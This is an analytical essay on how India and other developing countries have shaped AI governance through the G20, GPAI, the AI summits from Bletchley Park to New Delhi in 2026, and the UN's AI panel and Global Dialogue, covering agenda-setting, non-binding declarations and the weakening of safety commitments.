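Sukumar seems not to have written about these forums. None of the works that Ashoka University lists on his page is about the G20, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) or the AI summits, and no interview or newspaper column of his about them has been found. His name does not appear in Ashoka University's *Ashoka at AI Impact Summit 2026*, a long account of its part in the New Delhi summit. Still, he advised middle powers not to leave the discussion to the great powers, and India has since had several chances to act on that advice.

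A country can attend a meeting without choosing any of its topics, and even one that chooses every topic can end up with a non-binding text. Most of the disagreement over these forums stems from the difference between attending, setting the agenda and securing binding commitments, which host governments rarely discuss.

### The G20

The G20 is a group of large economies, so India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have long had seats while most developing countries have had none. That changed slightly in September 2023, when leaders meeting in New Delhi admitted the African Union, whose 55 member states now share one seat.

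The country that holds the yearly G20 presidency strongly influences the agenda, and India used its turn to promote DPI. Even seven months before the members agreed on a framework for DPI, few people expected them to, according to Chaudhuri (2023) in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*. The leaders endorsed DPI as a way to speed up development, welcomed a voluntary framework for it and supported India's plan for a global repository, according to Diplomatist's *The India Stack Goes Global*.

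India's IT ministry maintains the repository, an online collection to which governments can submit examples of their own systems. In *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Basu (2026) describes it as one case of a wider "repository diplomacy", along with the cybersecurity portal that India has promoted at the UN. Basu finds the results fairly modest. He thinks India likes such projects because they let it act as a leader of the Global South without taking sides.

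A health ministry in Malawi could use the repository to learn how another country issued digital IDs, but the ministry would still need money and engineers. Basu warns that listing good examples shouldn't distract governments from the harder work of sharing technology and paying for it. He also wants the entries to include criticism. An entry on Aadhaar, for example, would be more useful to a foreign official if it covered the people the system has shut out of welfare.

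India set the agenda here and got the outcome it wanted, partly because that outcome required almost nothing of the other members. But the agreement was about DPI, so it affects AI only indirectly. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Public Infrastructure*, Brazil kept the subject going during the next presidency, with more attention to digital identification and data governance. Developing countries held the presidency for four years in a row, ending with South Africa in 2025. The United States then took over, and a topic can fade quickly once its sponsor no longer holds the presidency.

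### GPAI

GPAI was harder to get into. It began in 2020 with 15 members, including India and Mexico, and it expected members to support the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. By the end of 2023 it had 29 members. Senegal was the only one from Africa, and China had never joined. GPAI's experts produced studies and pilot projects, so membership gave a government some influence over research but little over binding rules.

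India hosted the GPAI summit in December 2023 and chaired the partnership in 2024. The Mumbai think tank Gateway House expected India to draw on its workforce, universities and digital systems to steer the discussion. In July 2024, the members agreed in New Delhi to merge GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. The merger brought the total to 44 members, but nearly all the new ones were OECD countries. The main result of India's year as chair was to tie GPAI more closely to the OECD, which India doesn't belong to, although India and Senegal kept equal standing with the other members of the partnership.

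### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 100 participants. It focused on safety, especially the risks from the most capable models. According to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), 29 governments endorsed the Bletchley declaration, most of them from the Global North. India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the exceptions. Only ten countries signed a separate statement on safety testing.

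The Seoul summit in 2024 added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. Yet the ten countries and the EU that agreed there to link their AI safety institutes did not include India or any country from Africa or Latin America. These institutes test models, and governments outside the group have less influence over what they test for. If nobody involved speaks Swahili, for example, the testers may not notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in that language.

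India had a more central role at the 2025 Paris summit, which it co-hosted. Sixty-one countries signed a declaration that addressed unequal access to AI, but the US and the UK refused. The summit also produced a $400 million initiative for public interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The coalition's government members included India, Kenya, Morocco and Chile. Research ICT Africa reports that observers generally found fewer concrete results than at the earlier summits.

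Developing countries gained more say in the AI summits just as participating governments were asking less of AI companies. Developing countries probably didn't cause that change, since the US government had turned against safety rules by then and France wanted investment.

### What did governments agree in New Delhi?

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. India also let in the public, and estimates of the crowd range from 300,000 to 600,000.

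The declaration covers seven subjects, among them workers' skills, energy use, scientific research and access to AI resources. Under most of them, the governments "take note of" a new initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without promising to act on it. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons collects successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them, and the Trusted AI Commons gathers testing tools and benchmarks.

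The words "voluntary" and "non-binding" recur throughout. A Kenyan hospital that wants software to read chest X-rays might find a good Indian example in the Impact Commons, but no government has to help it pay for the software or the computers.

News reports give different numbers of signatories because governments kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the Indian government counted 88 countries and organizations on February 21 and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

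Those 90 countries include China, Russia and every member of the G7. The US signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says the signature may be a sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but the signature also shows that the text requires little of the countries that sign it.

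The official text from New Delhi doesn't mention DPI, although Research ICT Africa writes that the signatories committed to frameworks for cross-border DPI. India therefore got less written support there for its best-known policy than it had at the G20.

### Whose priorities came first?

Supporters of the summit have a good case that its agenda reflected developing countries' needs. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from a think tank that developing countries set up, presents the summit as proof that those needs can be central to the global discussion. Carnegie India's *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026) likewise treats the choice of a Global South host as a precedent. Affordable computing power and multilingual models matter a great deal to a country like Malawi, and they had been side issues at Bletchley Park.

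But India had its own reasons for choosing these subjects. ISAS, a Singaporean institute that studies South Asia, sees the talk of "democratizing" AI partly as a hedge against rules that rich countries dominate, and as a signal that governance shouldn't mean restrictive regulation. That suits a country with a large software industry, but it may suit a smaller country less if its main worry is how foreign companies treat its citizens.

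African governments were thinly represented. Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit* lists only two African heads of state as present, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Africa did have some influence over the preparations, since Rwanda had helped lead the working group on skills. But only 12 of the continent's 54 countries appear on the official list of signatories, compared with all 27 EU members. South Africa and Nigeria are not on the list.

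Nalwoga suspects that India consulted African governments too little or that the agenda didn't match their priorities. The signatures alone aren't enough to confirm this, since some governments may not have bothered to sign a text with no legal force. Still, it is awkward that a summit held in the name of the Global South got much more support from European governments than from African ones.

Brazil sent its president to the India summit and still had trouble getting its way. Dias (2026) reports in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that President Lula came to argue for multilateral rules and against the dominance of American technology companies. Alongside the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for AI and chips. CircleID's *AI the Squandered Opportunity in India* describes this as a geopolitical realignment with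 troubling consequences for Brazil and the rest of the Global South. India can reasonably answer that it needs chips. But the episode shows that developing countries don't form a bloc on AI, and that India won't always put the group's wishes ahead of its own supply needs.

India also did well financially. Its government announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Other developing countries got a more sympathetic agenda and access to some shared collections of tools. Research ICT Africa regrets that the middle powers did not form a new coalition in New Delhi, which might have given them a way to press their demands afterwards.

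### Companies and civil society

The summit was unusually open to people who only wanted to listen. India set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, and civil society organizations held sessions on the official program. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* how the organizers kept these organizations out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. They call the general problem a "participation paradox", in which governments invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but rarely let it help choose the agenda or make decisions.

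They work for the kind of organization that wants more access, so they have an interest here, but their account fits what others saw. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report that the only all-women panel, where speakers criticized corporate control of the debate, got the last slot on the last day in a far-off room. The dates also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

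The executives got more attention. The best-known picture of the week shows Modi hand in hand with the heads of mostly American AI companies. It is hard to say how much the companies influenced the declaration, since nobody has published a record of who asked for which wording. But on security, they got close to the best result they could have hoped for, because the governments went no further than recognizing the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

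### Did safety lose ground?

In Seoul, AI companies had promised to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. In New Delhi, they promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and contexts. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the most capable models, although Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away.

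In the podcast episode *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, disputes the idea that India left safety behind. His view has some support. IAPS concedes that several companies never published the safety plans they had promised in Seoul, so the older commitments were weaker than they looked. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also presented an international report on AI risks in New Delhi. Research ICT Africa complains that safety debates have ignored harms already common in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns and election interference.

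Testing in more languages would help with some of those harms, but it doesn't replace a promise to hold back a dangerous model. People in poor countries would be as exposed to such a model as anyone else. On balance, safety did become less of a priority, and the declaration doesn't make up for that with firm commitments on the harms that Research ICT Africa has in mind.

The declaration also lacks the kind of security norm that Sukumar thought middle powers might push for. India, as chair, could have proposed one, but the text includes a shared library of security tools instead.

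### The UN and Geneva

Every country has a seat at the UN, so it is the obvious place for governments that the smaller groups leave out. It now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members include Ravindran. It also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The UN planned the first Dialogue for July 2026, the same month as the panel's first annual report. Nalwoga called the report a crucial test of whether African priorities would get a proper hearing.

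South Centre wants the panel and the Dialogue to connect the summits' scattered initiatives with the UN's work. But according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, the researcher Marília Maciel argues that the New Delhi summit largely sidelined the UN processes and added to an already crowded field of charters and platforms. The UN's agencies may also be too slow for AI, and a Dialogue open to everyone can't make the US accept rules it has rejected.

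Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has said it will co-host the Geneva summit and hold another in 2028, but as of March 2026 nobody had confirmed this. The series has no secretariat, no open procedure for choosing hosts and no system for checking whether governments keep their promises. In the cybercrime talks that Sukumar studied, loose early discussions could grow into a treaty partly because the UN kept them going for years. The AI summits have a new host each time, who could easily drop India's initiatives.

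Geneva will also be harder to reach. A researcher from Nairobi, for example, will need a visa and enough money for a week in one of the world's most expensive cities. Alanoca and Okolo want the organizers to help people in this position attend. Hickok and colleagues would go further and involve them while governments are still writing the agenda.
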